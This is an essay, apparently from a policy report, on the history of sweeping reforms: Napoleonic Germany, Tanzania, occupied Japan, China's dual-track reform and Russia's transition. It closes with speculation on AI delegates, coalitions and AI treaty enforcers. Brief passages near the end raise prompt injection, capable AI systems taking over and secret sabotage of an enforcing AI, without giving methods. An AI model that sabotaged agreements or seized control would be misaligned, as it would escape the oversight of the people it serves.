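| Territories | Average years of reform by 1850, Acemoglu and colleagues | Average years of reform by 1850, Kopsidis and Bromley |
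|---|---|---|
| Under French rule | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Others west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| East of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a reform. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues date Bavaria's civil code to 1900, when a single code came into force across Germany. Kopsidis and Bromley use 1818, when Bavaria adopted a constitution, because they think the constitution had much the same effect on business as the code.

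Kopsidis and Bromley also doubt that Napoleon was as radical as his reputation suggests. To please the nobility, he let landlords redefine many feudal rights as ordinary property, which preserved those rights in south-western Germany until 1848. Berg issued a decree in 1811 against lords' commercial privileges, but local officials and landlords ignored it. Kopsidis and Bromley find a lasting effect implausible because French rule was so brief in most of the territories. They say that 5% of Germans lived under it for more than six years, but their own population figures give about 14%.

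Their alternative explanation is that places with established industry and nearby coal industrialised first. Acemoglu and colleagues had obtained similar but less certain estimates after leaving out the coal-producing Ruhr. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, therefore used more detailed figures for 447 Prussian counties. France had controlled 238 of them, and 204 of those were in the west, where landlords were weaker and industry was more advanced even before the French arrived. After accounting for such regional differences, Edwards found no evidence that French rule had helped the late nineteenth-century economy. He also found no support for an earlier claim by the economists Lecce and Ogliari that French reforms succeeded where the local culture was closer to France's.

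The French case is therefore decent evidence that outsiders can impose sweeping legal change without lasting economic damage, but weak evidence that they can make a country richer. It is more informative about which reforms survive. French law left little behind where it was in force for only a few years before the old ruler returned, but in the Rhineland, where it lasted nearly twenty years, people came to defend it against a new ruler.

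### Forced villages in Tanzania

When Tanzania became independent in 1961, most of its people lived on scattered farms. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water and where families would farm partly in common. He called this policy *ujamaa*, or "familyhood", and in the late 1960s he insisted that nobody could be forced into it. By 1973 only about two million people, or 15% of the population, had joined. That November, Nyerere ordered everyone in the countryside to live in villages by the end of 1976.

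Soldiers, militia and party officials moved people by lorry, and in some places burned their old houses so that they could not return. The political scientist James Scott estimates that at least five million people moved. The government was reorganising the lives of mostly poor farmers, whose work fed the country, whereas the Meiji leaders and the French were breaking the power of an aristocracy.

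Officials often chose sites beside roads, which were easy for lorries and inspectors to reach but less suitable for crops. Many families now lived several kilometres from their fields and could not guard them against birds and wild pigs. Land near the villages wore out because too many people used it. Before the moves, a farmer might have kept one plot on a hillside and another in a damp valley so that no single season could ruin both. The same farmer might now have a strip in a large block where everyone grew the same crop. Some of the moves took place during planting or harvest.

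Tanzania had to import a great deal of food between 1973 and 1975. It also suffered a severe drought and a steep rise in oil prices in those years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the shortage villagisation caused. Some of the promised services arrived, and school attendance and literacy rose sharply. Communal farming largely failed, and many families gradually moved back towards their old land in the following years.

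Scott argues in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that the planners had a picture of modern farming, with straight rows of houses, big fields, single crops and tractors, and took the picture as proof that it would work. He calls this an "aesthetic conviction", compares it to a religious faith that evidence could hardly shake, and denies that the planners were too scientific. The farmers' scattered plots looked backward to the planners, but often reflected detailed, unwritten knowledge of soil and rain.

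Scott argues that the worst disasters of state planning combine four things: a state that simplifies society to administer it, great confidence in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. Tanzania allowed only one party on the mainland and judged local officials by how many people they moved. It also had a successful model in the Ruvuma region, where farmers had organised their own communal villages, but the ruling party dissolved their association in 1969 because the party did not control it.

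In his review *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist J. Bradford DeLong grouped Scott's book with the arguments that Hayek and other Austrian economists had long made against central planning. Scott is wary of the association because he thinks large companies and markets can also flatten local variety.

The Meiji land tax poses a problem for his account. Japanese officials also measured every field, replaced varied local customs with a uniform rule, and sent troops against people who resisted. But they set the amount a farmer owed and left him to decide where to live, what to plant and when. The Tanzanian planners made those decisions for farmers, so they needed to know far more for their scheme to succeed.

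### Japan under occupation

The United States occupied Japan from 1945 to 1952, under General Douglas MacArthur for most of that time. In the first two years his staff set out to remove the people and institutions they blamed for the war. They barred about 200,000 people from public life, legalised trade unions and secured the vote for women. When the Japanese government proposed only modest changes to the 1889 constitution, MacArthur's staff wrote a new one in about a week in February 1946. It reduced the emperor to a symbol, renounced war and made the cabinet answer to parliament.

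The Americans governed mostly through Japanese ministries, which gave Japanese officials some influence over the results. For example, MacArthur's staff wanted a parliament with one chamber, but Japanese negotiators won a second. Parliament then debated and amended the draft constitution before adopting it.

Land reform in Japan is the clearest example of the government and the occupation authorities working together. Officials in the agriculture ministry had wanted to help tenants since before the war, and drafted a bill within months of the surrender. The occupation authorities thought it too weak and pressed for a stronger one. The government then bought all the land of absentee landlords and most of what local landlords rented out beyond about one hectare, and sold it cheaply to the tenants. More than 10,000 local committees, each with five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers,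 decided which fields to transfer. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to about 10% by 1950.

Landlords received compensation at prices fixed before years of extreme inflation, so they lost most of the value of their land, and under foreign occupation they could do little about it. By the time the occupation ended, millions of families owned their farms and voted, and no party wanted to take the land back. The reform made the countryside much more equal but probably did less for harvests, as the economist Toshihiko Kawagoe concluded in a 1999 study for the World Bank.

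Other reforms did not last. As the Cold War intensified, the American government began to care more about having a prosperous ally than breaking up Japanese companies. The authorities had listed 325 firms as too powerful but broke up only 11, and many business groups later re-formed around banks. Public employees lost the right to strike in 1948. After the Americans left, the Japanese government put the police back under stronger central control in 1954 and replaced elected school boards with appointed ones in 1956. Most of the people the Americans had barred from public life had already returned to it.

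Foreigners wrote Japan's constitution at great speed, yet nobody amended it for more than 75 years. After 2016, parties that favoured revision at times held the two-thirds majority in both chambers needed to call a referendum, but they never agreed on a specific amendment and passed it. Many voters also valued the clause renouncing war. The government did reinterpret that clause, and in 1954 it created a military called the Self-Defense Forces.

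The reforms that lasted benefited many people in Japan, some of whom had wanted them before the war. Men had held equal voting rights since 1925, and tenants' unions and campaigners for women's votes had been active in the 1920s. The elected school boards and local police forces had fewer defenders and did not last.

### How unusual were Japan and Germany?

American politicians have often cited post-war Japan and West Germany as evidence that an occupier can build a democracy. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) examines seventy twentieth-century cases in which one government forcibly removed another country's leader and left the country formally independent. It compares these countries with similar ones that had no such intervention, because outsiders may choose countries where democracy was always unlikely, which would make intervention look worse than it is.

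On average, foreign intervention made almost no difference to how democratic a country became. In *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a summary of the research for policymakers, Downes and Monten add that democracies that intervened did no better than dictatorships, and the United States did no better than other democracies. Replacing a leader without changing the country's institutions was the least promising approach. The Shah of Iran and Augusto Pinochet, who both took power in coups that the United States supported, had strong reason to avoid a free election.

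Building new institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, helped only where conditions were already favourable. Downes and Monten found that a country's chances were better if it was economically developed, had few ethnic or social divisions, and had some experience of representative government. Japan and West Germany were industrial countries with relatively homogeneous populations, and both had previously had elected parliaments, Japan's dating from the Meiji constitution. In Iraq, Sunni and Shia Muslims were deeply divided, and the 2003 invasion set off a violent conflict between them.

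When the Allies drove the Germans out of France, Belgium and the Netherlands, they restored democracies that had existed before the occupation, so these cases are weaker evidence than they seem that democracy can be imposed from outside. Governments are most tempted to intervene in poor, weak states because these are the easiest to overthrow, but a new democracy is least likely to survive there.

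A review by political scientist Mark Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, suggests that Downes and Monten's findings are less bleak than the headline. Efforts to build democratic institutions had a clear positive association with democracy across the full dataset. The association weakened to the edge of statistical significance only when Downes and Monten compared closely matched countries. Peceny agrees that the matched comparison deserves more weight, but points out that their definition leaves out many relevant cases. These include failed attempts to overthrow a government, American pressure on allies such as El Salvador, and peace settlements backed by foreign troops, such as the one in Bosnia. Including all of these might well leave the average unchanged.

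A cruder count gives a similar result. In 2003 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, listed 18 occasions when the United States had used force to impose democracy. Democracy had lasted in five places: Germany, Japan, Italy, Panama and Grenada.

Failure can also be much worse than a return to dictatorship. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes reports that between 1816 and 2008, foreign-imposed regime change more than doubled the chance of a civil war in the next ten years. The increase was greatest when outsiders installed a new ruler, who was usually an autocrat.

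### Popper's case for piecemeal reform

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general argument against wholesale reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted the "utopian" reformer, who rebuilds everything to match a blueprint of an ideal society, with the "piecemeal" reformer, who changes an institution to reduce an urgent evil such as unemployment.

His central point was that a government can learn from its mistakes more easily when it makes small reforms. If it introduces unemployment insurance and something goes wrong, it has a fair chance of finding the cause. If it changes land ownership, schooling, taxes and where people live all at once, it cannot easily tell which change did the damage. Large plans also annoy a lot of people, including many with selfish motives, so planners get used to ignoring complaints and miss the reasonable ones. Since a new society takes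 decades to build, the people who finish it may no longer want what its designers wanted.

Nyerere's villages fit this description closely. A farmer who said the soil was too poor could expect an official to treat him as an obstacle to progress. But Popper counted even national schemes for health insurance and education as piecemeal, so long as the reformers aimed at a definite problem, watched the results and were prepared to be wrong. By that standard Japan's land reform was piecemeal, although it affected a third of the country's farmland in about four years.

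The main reply to Popper is that some reforms work only as a package. Suppose a law ties peasants to their lord's land, and guild rules keep newcomers out of the trades in town. Freeing the peasants alone causes a loss of 5, because they leave the farms and cannot find work. Opening the trades alone also causes a loss of 5, because the guilds stop training apprentices and no workers arrive to replace them. Doing both brings a gain of 20. A government that tried one change at a time, and kept only what helped, would reject each change and never discover the gain. The same reasoning appears throughout the long dispute over how quickly Russia and China should have moved to markets.

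This argument also has a political version, in which an elite that loses one privilege can use the others to get it back. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the French reforms may have worked because they attacked so many of these privileges at once, as the reforms in Germany and Japan did after 1945, but they say they have no evidence for this explanation. It also fits poorly with Hanover and Brunswick, where the French introduced much the same reforms and the old rulers still reversed most of them.

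Some changes have to be made all at once, as when Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in September 1967. But the aim was simple, engineers had years to prepare, and everybody could see within hours whether the switch had worked. It is much harder to tell whether a plan to reform a whole society is right. Someone who believes that all its parts must be introduced together can always blame a failure on a missing part, and a reformer who thinks that way will respond to bad results by pushing the reforms further.

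Trying the package in one region first would often meet both concerns, because it lets the parts work together and limits the damage if they do not. Some reforms cannot be introduced this way, including the abolition of the Japanese domains, since a few lords who kept their armies could have threatened the rest.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Capable administration seems to matter most for reforms that depend on detailed local knowledge. Both Japanese governments had experienced officials and good land records, and the post-war government also had village committees that knew each field. Tanzania had few trained administrators and asked them to do something much harder. Removing a barrier, such as compulsory guild membership, requires less work from officials, although they can still defeat the reform by doing nothing, as happened with Berg's decree of 1811.

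Whether a reform survives depends more on local allies. Japanese tenants kept their new land after the Americans left, and the Rhineland kept French legal codes after French rule ended. Tanzanian farmers had been promised better services, but relatively few of them wanted communal fields enough to defend them. A reform can create its own allies, since a tenant who becomes an owner has a new reason to support it. This takes time, which may be why three years of French rule in Hanover had so little lasting effect.

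Japan's government kept the peace in 1871 by compensating the lords, who still had armies, for their losses. It gave the samurai poorer terms in 1876, which helped cause a revolt. Yet Japan's landlords lost most of their wealth after 1945 without any fighting. The most likely explanation is that compensation matters most when the losers can resist. It may still be fair to compensate people who cannot resist.

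The Meiji government was fairly clearly more responsive to feedback than Nyerere's, though it mostly listened to farmers only after they had rioted. Reforms that are easy to undo limit the harm from mistakes, but they also give the old rulers a chance to return. The Meiji leaders dealt with this by making it very hard to bring back the domains, while changing tax rates and school rules whenever they needed to.

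Four cases cannot establish any of this. Five conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover at most four. Tanzania was also poorer than Japan, newly independent and short of rain, and any of these differences might explain its food shortages. The two Japanese cases are not independent of each other, because the American occupiers worked through a state that the Meiji leaders had built. Historians remember these reforms because their results were dramatic, and the many less dramatic reforms that partly worked might show a different pattern.

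Whether a reform seems to have worked can depend on when it is judged. In 1905, after Japan had beaten Russia, the Meiji reforms looked like an almost complete success. By 1945 Japan's cities were in ruins, and the Americans began dismantling the independent military and the landlord class that had grown up under those reforms.

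## Can reform be designed so that almost nobody loses?

A government can sometimes reform an economy with very few losers if it leaves existing entitlements in force and applies new rules only to everything beyond them. Economists call this dual-track reform, and China used it in the 1980s to build markets for grain, coal, steel and labour. It works only where the state can still enforce the old entitlements, and the Soviet Union was losing that ability when it tried something similar. Without such protection, even a reform that would benefit most people can fail, because people do not know whether they will gain and do not trust the winners to compensate them if they lose.

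### Why voters reject reforms that would help most of them

Reforms may be unpopular because people cannot tell how they will be affected personally. Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, thinks this is a better explanation than the common one, that reforms hurt before they help. He found little evidence for the common explanation, and cites research on countries that reformed with World Bank loans in the 1980s, where growth rose by about two percentage points within a few years.

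He imagines 100 voters considering a reform that would raise the incomes of 51 of them by 5 each and lower those of the other 49 by 1 each. The total gain would be 206. If everyone knew which group they were in, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. But suppose only 49 of the winners know who they are. The other 51 voters know that two of them will win and 49 will lose, but not which. On average, each of them can expect

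(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76.

All 51 vote no, so the reform fails. Nobody in the example is foolish or especially afraid of risk, and everyone agrees on the total gain.

The example illustrates a theory from Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991). They show that voters can also make the opposite mistake. In one of their cases, 90% of people expect a small gain from a reform, but 70% end up losing. Those people soon find out and can vote to reverse the reform. But if voters wrongly reject a reform, nobody learns who would have gained. Uncertainty therefore tends to favour a country's existing rules.

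Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies to foreign trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the reforms' strongest defenders. This fits the theory, since few factory owners could have predicted which firms would do well.

It also fits a simpler explanation. Bryan Caplan argues in *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform* that voters often do not understand economics and underestimate how much reform would help them. The factory owners may have been unsure about their own firms or wrong about trade. The difference matters to a reformer. Compensation could reassure people who fear being among a minority of losers, but people who wrongly expected everyone to lose would ask for far too much of it.

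### Why a promise to compensate may not help

The winners in Rodrik's example could leave everybody better off by paying each loser 1.50, which would cost each winner 1.44. But once the reform is in place, the 51 winners know who they are and have the majority they need to cancel the payments and keep the reform. The uncertain voters foresee this and still vote no. This is a commitment problem like the one between Acemoglu's king and his subjects, except that here the party nobody can trust is a future majority.

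Paying in advance would solve this. If the 49 people who know they will win gave 1 to each of the other 51 before the vote, at a cost of 1.04 each, nobody would end up worse off. But the winners would have to find the money before the reform made them richer. A government could issue bonds instead, as Japan did to buy out the samurai, though the losers would then have to trust it to keep paying.

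### How China kept the plan and added a market

In the late 1970s, the Chinese state told farms and factories how much to deliver, to whom and at what price. Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland explained in *Reform without Losers* (2000) how China created markets without first abolishing these plans. Producers still had to deliver their old quotas at the old prices, and buyers could still claim their old rations. They could freely trade anything beyond that.

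Suppose a mine has to sell 100 tons of coal a year to a power station at a plan price of 50 a ton. The coal costs 40 a ton to dig and is worth 120 a ton to the power station. The mine could dig another 50 tons at a cost of 70 a ton, and a brickworks would pay up to 100 a ton for them, but the plan leaves the brickworks out. Under dual-track reform, the mine still delivers the first 100 tons at 50 and sells the other 50 tons at a market price of, say, 90. The government could instead abolish the plan and let all the coal sell for 90. The yearly gains would then be:

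| | Mine | Power station | Brickworks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 1,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Dual track | 2,000 | 7,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Single market price | 6,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

Both reforms raise the total by 1,500, because both lead the mine to dig the extra coal. The dual track's quota does not discourage this, since the mine earns the full market price on every ton beyond the quota. But the single price also moves 4,000 from the power station to the mine, which gives the power station a strong reason to oppose the single price but not the dual track.

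Trading can also correct inefficiencies in the plan. A mine where coal was expensive to dig could buy coal on the market and deliver it to fill its quota. China let farmers do this with grain. Qian (2002), in *How Reform Worked in China*, adds that the government needed no new information about who stood to lose, because the old plan already listed what everyone gave and received. The government could also use the officials who had always run the plan.

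Qian's figures show that the old track changed fairly little while the economy grew around it:

| | Old track | Everything beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Grain, 1978 to 1988 (million tons) | 47.8 to 50.5 | 257 to 344 |
| Coal, 1981 to 1989 (million tons) | 329 to 427 | 293 to 628 |
| Jobs, 1978 to 1994 (millions) | 74.5 to 83.6 | 48.9 to 233 |

For jobs, the old track was permanent posts in the state sector, which existing staff kept, but from 1980 the state hired most new workers on more flexible contracts. Planned coal deliveries rose mainly because the state opened new mines. In steel, the plan's share fell from 52% in 1981 to 30% in 1990, and most of the extra steel came from large state firms. The market therefore changed how old firms behaved as well as attracting new ones.

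These figures are good evidence that a market can grow beside a plan, but they do not show how much of the growth the two tracks caused. Grain harvests also rose because families took over farming from collectives, and because the state had invested in rural research and infrastructure in the 1970s.

They also do not show that nobody lost. The reforms kept the old burdens along with the old entitlements, so farmers still had to sell some grain cheaply to feed the cities. The protection was temporary. China phased out most plan prices in the early 1990s, and later in the decade state firms began laying off workers, eventually more than 25 million of them. Qian himself counts the large state firms as the great failure of the reforms.

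### What can go wrong with two prices

If the market pays 90 for coal and the plan pays 50, the mine will be tempted to skip its deliveries to the power station. The coal is worth 120 to the power station, but the rules let it pay only 50, so a second brickworks, to which the coal is worth 100, can outbid it. Each ton that goes to the brickworks instead wastes 20, and the loss is greater if factories then have to shut down for lack of electricity.

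Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, show that such diversion can be substantial when private firms can offer any price and state firms cannot. They had in mind Russia's partial reforms, which began in 1988, and China's earlier ones. Lau, Qian and Roland, in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, accept that the state must keep enforcing the plan, and add that the plan must have been feasible to begin with, because a government cannot protect rations it was never able to deliver.

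Having two prices also encourages corruption. An official who could get coal at 50 and sell it at 90 made 40 a ton. Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, argues that "reform without losers" leaves out this trade, which created a class of people who lived off the price gap. He traces much of China's later wealth inequality to it. Nobody would be worse off if the power station openly resold its own ration and kept the money, but if its manager sold the coal and pocketed the proceeds, the station would lose coal without being paid for it. Anger at officials who profited this way was one cause of the 1989 protests.

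The method also needs a record of who is entitled to how much. If a government holds down the price of petrol and lets anyone buy as much as they like, there are no quotas to freeze. The government would first have to decide how much cheap petrol each driver deserved, and drivers would argue about that.

### Small steps or one rapid package

Dual-track reform is one kind of gradual reform. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) make a more general case for moving gradually when nobody knows whether a reform will work. Suppose a reform is equally likely to succeed, with a gain of 30, or to fail. If the government introduces everything at once, undoing a failure means a loss of 40, so the reform is worth −5 on average and people reject it. If the government instead starts with a small part that reveals whether the rest will work, undoing a failure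 means a loss of only 5, while the delay cuts the gain from success to 27. The trial is worth 11 on average, so people accept it.

A successful first step can also create supporters for the next one. Farmers who have begun selling grain on the market will want to buy fertiliser there too. Dewatripont and Roland therefore advise governments to begin with the reforms that win the most useful allies.

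Moving in stages may also make compensation cheaper. Suppose three workers would lose 10, 20 and 30 by leaving a state factory, but only they know who would lose what. To close the factory at once with everyone's agreement, the government has to offer each of them 30, or 90 in total, because anyone could claim to be the worst off. In an earlier model by Dewatripont and Roland, the government first buys out the workers who would lose least, and later makes better offers to the others. Here that could cost as little as 60. But workers might hold out for the later offers, so the saving depends on how much control the government has over what it proposes and when.

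The risk of reversal strengthens the case for small steps. *Gradualism versus Big Bang* uses earlier estimates from post-communist countries to simulate the two strategies, and finds that even a fairly small chance of reversal makes gradual reform the better choice. The result is only as reliable as those estimates, which come from a few very different countries.

The main argument for rapid reform is that gradual reform may stop halfway. Some reforms work only together, such as freeing the peasants and opening the trades in the earlier example. People who profit from the halfway stage may also try to block the next one. An official who earns 40 on every ton of coal, for example, has a reason to oppose a single price. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* points out that rapid and gradual reformers both want to make reform irreversible. Rapid reformers try to make it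 too difficult for the next government to reverse, while gradual reformers try to win enough supporters at each stage to prevent a reversal.

Poland chose to reform quickly. On 1 January 1990, with the country close to hyperinflation, the finance minister Leszek Balcerowicz introduced a sweeping package of market reforms. He believed he had a short period of "extraordinary politics" before normal opposition returned. Former communists won the 1993 election but did not dare undo his main reforms. Rodrik concluded that Poland was in much better shape than it would have been under a slower plan.

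The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that the package did too little for people who lost their jobs because reformers had not consulted those affected. He also found that Poles came to trust the army and the police more than their elected institutions. But unemployment was nearly as high in Hungary, which reformed more slowly, and former communists won the 1994 election there too. Gradual reform evidently protected people from unemployment only when it also protected their jobs, as it did in China.

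### How much of Russia's collapse was due to speed?

Russia freed most of its prices in January 1992 and privatised thousands of state firms over the next few years. According to figures in Rodrik's article, Russia's output fell by an average of 14.7% a year in the first three years of the transition, compared with 5.5% in Poland. Critics of rapid reform say that a market needs courts, banks and regulators, and that creating these takes longer than freeing prices.

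Defenders of rapid reform reply that Russia did not really carry it out. Rodrik lists Russia as a weak reformer, partly because the government failed to control inflation, which was still 336% in 1994. Output fell by 5.5% to 10.1% a year in the four countries he calls strong reformers, and by 14.4% to 17.8% in the three weak ones, Russia, Ukraine and Moldova. If speed had been the main cause of the collapse, Ukraine should have done much better than Poland.

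This comparison has problems too. Rodrik counts 1991 as the first year of Russia's transition, but the Soviet Union was breaking up that year and most prices were still under state control, so some of the fall came before the rapid reform. A collapsing country may also be unable to reform properly, so the collapse may have caused the weak reform rather than resulted from it. *Introduction to Transition*, course notes from 2007, points out that Belarus and Uzbekistan seemed to be among the best performers in the former Soviet Union despite having reformed the least.

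Some of the recorded fall was not a real loss, because Soviet factories had produced many goods that nobody wanted. But life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, so many people clearly suffered. Researchers disagree about how much of this the reforms caused.

China looks like the obvious alternative to Russia, but it began with a different workforce. Qian notes that China's economy grew from less than half the size of Russia's in 1988 to more than twice its size ten years later. Neither country had reliable courts or secure property rights, so their absence cannot explain the difference. But over 70% of Chinese workers were in farming when the reforms began, and millions of them could move to new firms without leaving a protected state job. Most Russians already worked for the state in towns. Qian rightly replies that most of China's growth came from outside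 agriculture, but many of the workers who produced it came from farms.

When Russia freed its prices in 1992, it probably could not have frozen its plan as China had, because little of the plan was left. The Soviet Union had let state firms make more of their own decisions in 1988, and the authority that enforced their deliveries then collapsed.

Speed is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the early collapse, but it may have done more lasting harm in privatisation. Russia's reformers sold state firms quickly, partly so that a future communist government could not take them back. They succeeded, but this also made mistakes hard to correct, because a government cannot recover a company as easily as it can change a bad price. In 1995, for example, the government let a few bankers acquire some of the country's most valuable oil and metal companies very cheaply.

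### Could AI pay the losers first?

Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, expects AI agents to mobilise people, negotiate for them and check agreements cheaply. If agents can do this, they might find the people a reform would hurt and arrange to pay them before it starts. In Krier's example, 10,000 residents would be paid this way, each naming a price before a factory raises its emissions.

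In Rodrik's example, AI delegates could collect 1.04 from each of the 49 known winners and leave the money with a third party, who would pay the other 51 voters if the reform passed, so no future majority could cancel the payments. The winners would still have to raise the money in advance, though they could afford more if AI made the economy grow quickly. Each winner would also prefer the others to pay, so their contracts would have to bind all of them or none.

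Identifying the losers without paying them could make things worse for them. Suppose an AI system worked out which two of the 51 uncertain voters would win, and told them. The reform would then pass by 51 votes to 49, and the winners would no longer need to offer the losers anything. People who may lose therefore do better to agree on compensation while the winners still need their votes.

Somebody would also have to decide how much each person was going to lose, and people have a reason to exaggerate. China largely avoided this problem by continuing to supply the power station with cheap coal, so it did not have to find out what that coal was worth to the station. Reformers could not do the same for someone whose losses no plan has ever recorded, such as a shopkeeper whose customers may move away. Her delegate would have to estimate what she might lose, and the people compensating her would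 have to believe the estimate.

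## How might AI-assisted cooperation spread step by step?

AI-assisted cooperation could spread gradually if each success made people willing to use it for something larger. Krier expects this to happen among colleagues and neighbours, Ammann among coalitions, and *freeing thucydides* among rival powers. The tools in use by 2026 were far from any of these. The British government used one to sort the public's opinions, and a leading arbitration body offered another for small building disputes, but people still made the decisions.

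### From thermostats to planning disputes

Krier thinks people will first let delegates set the office thermostat, share out facilities in an apartment block and divide household chores. If this goes well, they will trust delegates with more. The methods that settled a parking dispute could then settle a planning dispute, and later help fund national public goods or perhaps even resolve disputes between states.

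This path works only if people's trust reflects how well a delegate serves them. Krier relies on competition to ensure this, because users who notice a disloyal delegate can switch to another. An office worker can easily tell when a thermostat deal has made her office too cold. She would find it much harder to judge a deal over a new building, because she would have to compare it with the deal a better delegate might have struck. Anthropic's staff could make such comparisons, but still rated the weaker model's deals as equally fair. People might therefore learn to trust delegates on deals that are easy to judge, and then rely on them for deals where they would miss the mistakes.

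Larger matters also need permission from whoever controls them. When Krier lived in London, his neighbourhood largely barred cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. He would let taxis pay a fee to cut through, and let genuine emergencies through free. However much drivers and residents trusted their AI delegates, they could not arrange this themselves, as colleagues can with a thermostat. The council would have to give up some of its control over the road.

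Some steps might be voluntary only in name. Krier imagines a health insurer that offers a large discount to customers whose AI delegates discourage them from buying sugary food. Someone who could not afford the full premium would have little choice but to accept. Insurers could spread the use of delegates faster than trust between neighbours would, but the insurers would set the terms.

### Coalitions that become safer to join

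Ammann's coalitions would invest part of what they gain from cooperating. Some of the money would go to defences, such as early detection of new diseases and software that engineers can prove secure. Some would go to benefits reserved for members, which economists call club goods. These would give outsiders a reason to join, since they could enjoy many of the defences without paying for them. Each new member would add to the money available, which would make joining a coalition more attractive and attacking one less so.

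Suppose several towns each have property worth 100 and each pay 5 towards the same security software. Every 1 they spend forces an attacker to spend 2. The attacker's profit depends on how many towns have joined, and on whether breaking in once opens one town or all of them:

| Towns in the coalition | Cost of an attack | Profit from robbing one town | Profit if one break-in opens every town |
|---|---|---|---|
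| 1 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 20 | 200 | -100 | 1,800 |

If an attacker can rob only one town at a time, the coalition becomes safe once it has ten members. A coalition of five is still worth attacking, though, so the earliest members need some other reason to join, such as good deals with each other. But if a single flaw exposes every member, growth only makes the coalition a richer target. Ammann recognises a version of this danger when she notes that prompt injection will do more damage as AI agents run more of the economy.

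Ammann's path therefore depends on defence using few enough resources to leave some for everything else. She guesses that it does, because in a vast universe a hostile actor may do better by expanding elsewhere than by fighting. One reader of her essay replied that anything that copies itself quickly will take whatever it can reach, and that algae, for example, do not avoid contested water. Ammann accepts that there may be little anyone can do if attackers have the advantage. Nobody knows yet whether they do, so she would build the coalitions anyway.

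Her account also requires very capable AI systems to join this cooperation rather than take over. She suggests that respecting existing property rights could be a convenient rule for many different AI systems to agree on, and that keeping humans around would use few of an advanced civilisation's resources. Neither reason would be enough if the systems were hostile to people, so she relies on developers making them well disposed towards people from the start.

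### Small treaties between rivals

*freeing thucydides* proposes an AI system that could hold rival powers to a promise to disarm. The system would control weapons and follow agreed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee to do. The rivals' own AI systems would negotiate the terms. The rivals might train the enforcing system together and hold it in joint custody, so that neither side could change it alone.

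This requires AI systems that can design such a deal and leaders who trust them. The essay concedes that inspecting an AI system does not reveal how it will behave, and that one side might secretly sabotage the enforcer. But it argues that the deal only has to be better than the alternative, which may be a pre-emptive war. It also predicts that leaders will trust AI more once AI runs much of their armies and economies. The systems advising a leader to sign might then be the ones that would enforce the deal, so the leader would also want advice from another source.

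The essay predicts that small agreements will grow quickly once they begin. Two sides that could both accept a permanent settlement would rather have one than keep paying for armies and risk losing a later contest. But a small agreement can change who is stronger before the next one. For example, a limit on missiles helps the side with more ships. Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands partly because it feared what he would demand next.

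One reader objected that war might come before cooperation spreads, because rising stakes could make the fear of losing everything intolerable, and wanted an argument that AI would improve coordination faster than it increased this danger. The essay grants that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but also predicts that higher stakes will push rivals towards negotiating.

The earlier example of two equally strong countries, one of which will be much stronger from next year, shows why it matters when an enforcer becomes available. If both trust an enforcer this year, they can permanently divide the territory's income on terms that each prefers to the 490 it could expect from war. If the enforcer will be ready only next year, the declining country can expect about 280 in total from peace, even if it keeps all of this year's income. It therefore attacks now, although both countries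 know that an enforcer is coming.

### AI in public consultations

The British government's tool Consult sorts replies to public consultations into themes. In a review of the water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results (UK government, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*).

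Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison overstates Consult's advantage, since matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. Consult was still slightly ahead on a standard score that runs from 0 to 1 and compares one pair at a time. It got 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other, though the evaluation was published by the government that built Consult.

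Britain holds around 500 public consultations a year, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Incubator, a government team, was testing Consult, its tool for processing the responses, on only a small number of live consultations. By July 2026 more officials wanted to use Consult than the team could serve, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) announced a waiting list and a full rollout in 2027.

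Officials decide whether to use Consult, and the themes it identifies do not bind ministers or anyone else. Consult could help a mediator learn what a large population wants, but it has no step for asking people what they would give up in return.

### AI in arbitration and shopping

In arbitration, two parties let a private judge settle their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the decision. The American Arbitration Association (2025), in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, announced an AI tool for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. The National Law Review reports that claims are limited to $25,000, and Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* puts the filing fee at $2,500, a tenth of the largest permitted claim.

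*AI Arbitrator*, from the American Arbitration Association, describes a tool that summarises each side's documents for the parties to correct. The tool then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which the parties do not see. A human arbitrator revises the draft and issues the final award, which binds both sides. The association does not expect people to trust a machine that gives an answer at the press of a button.

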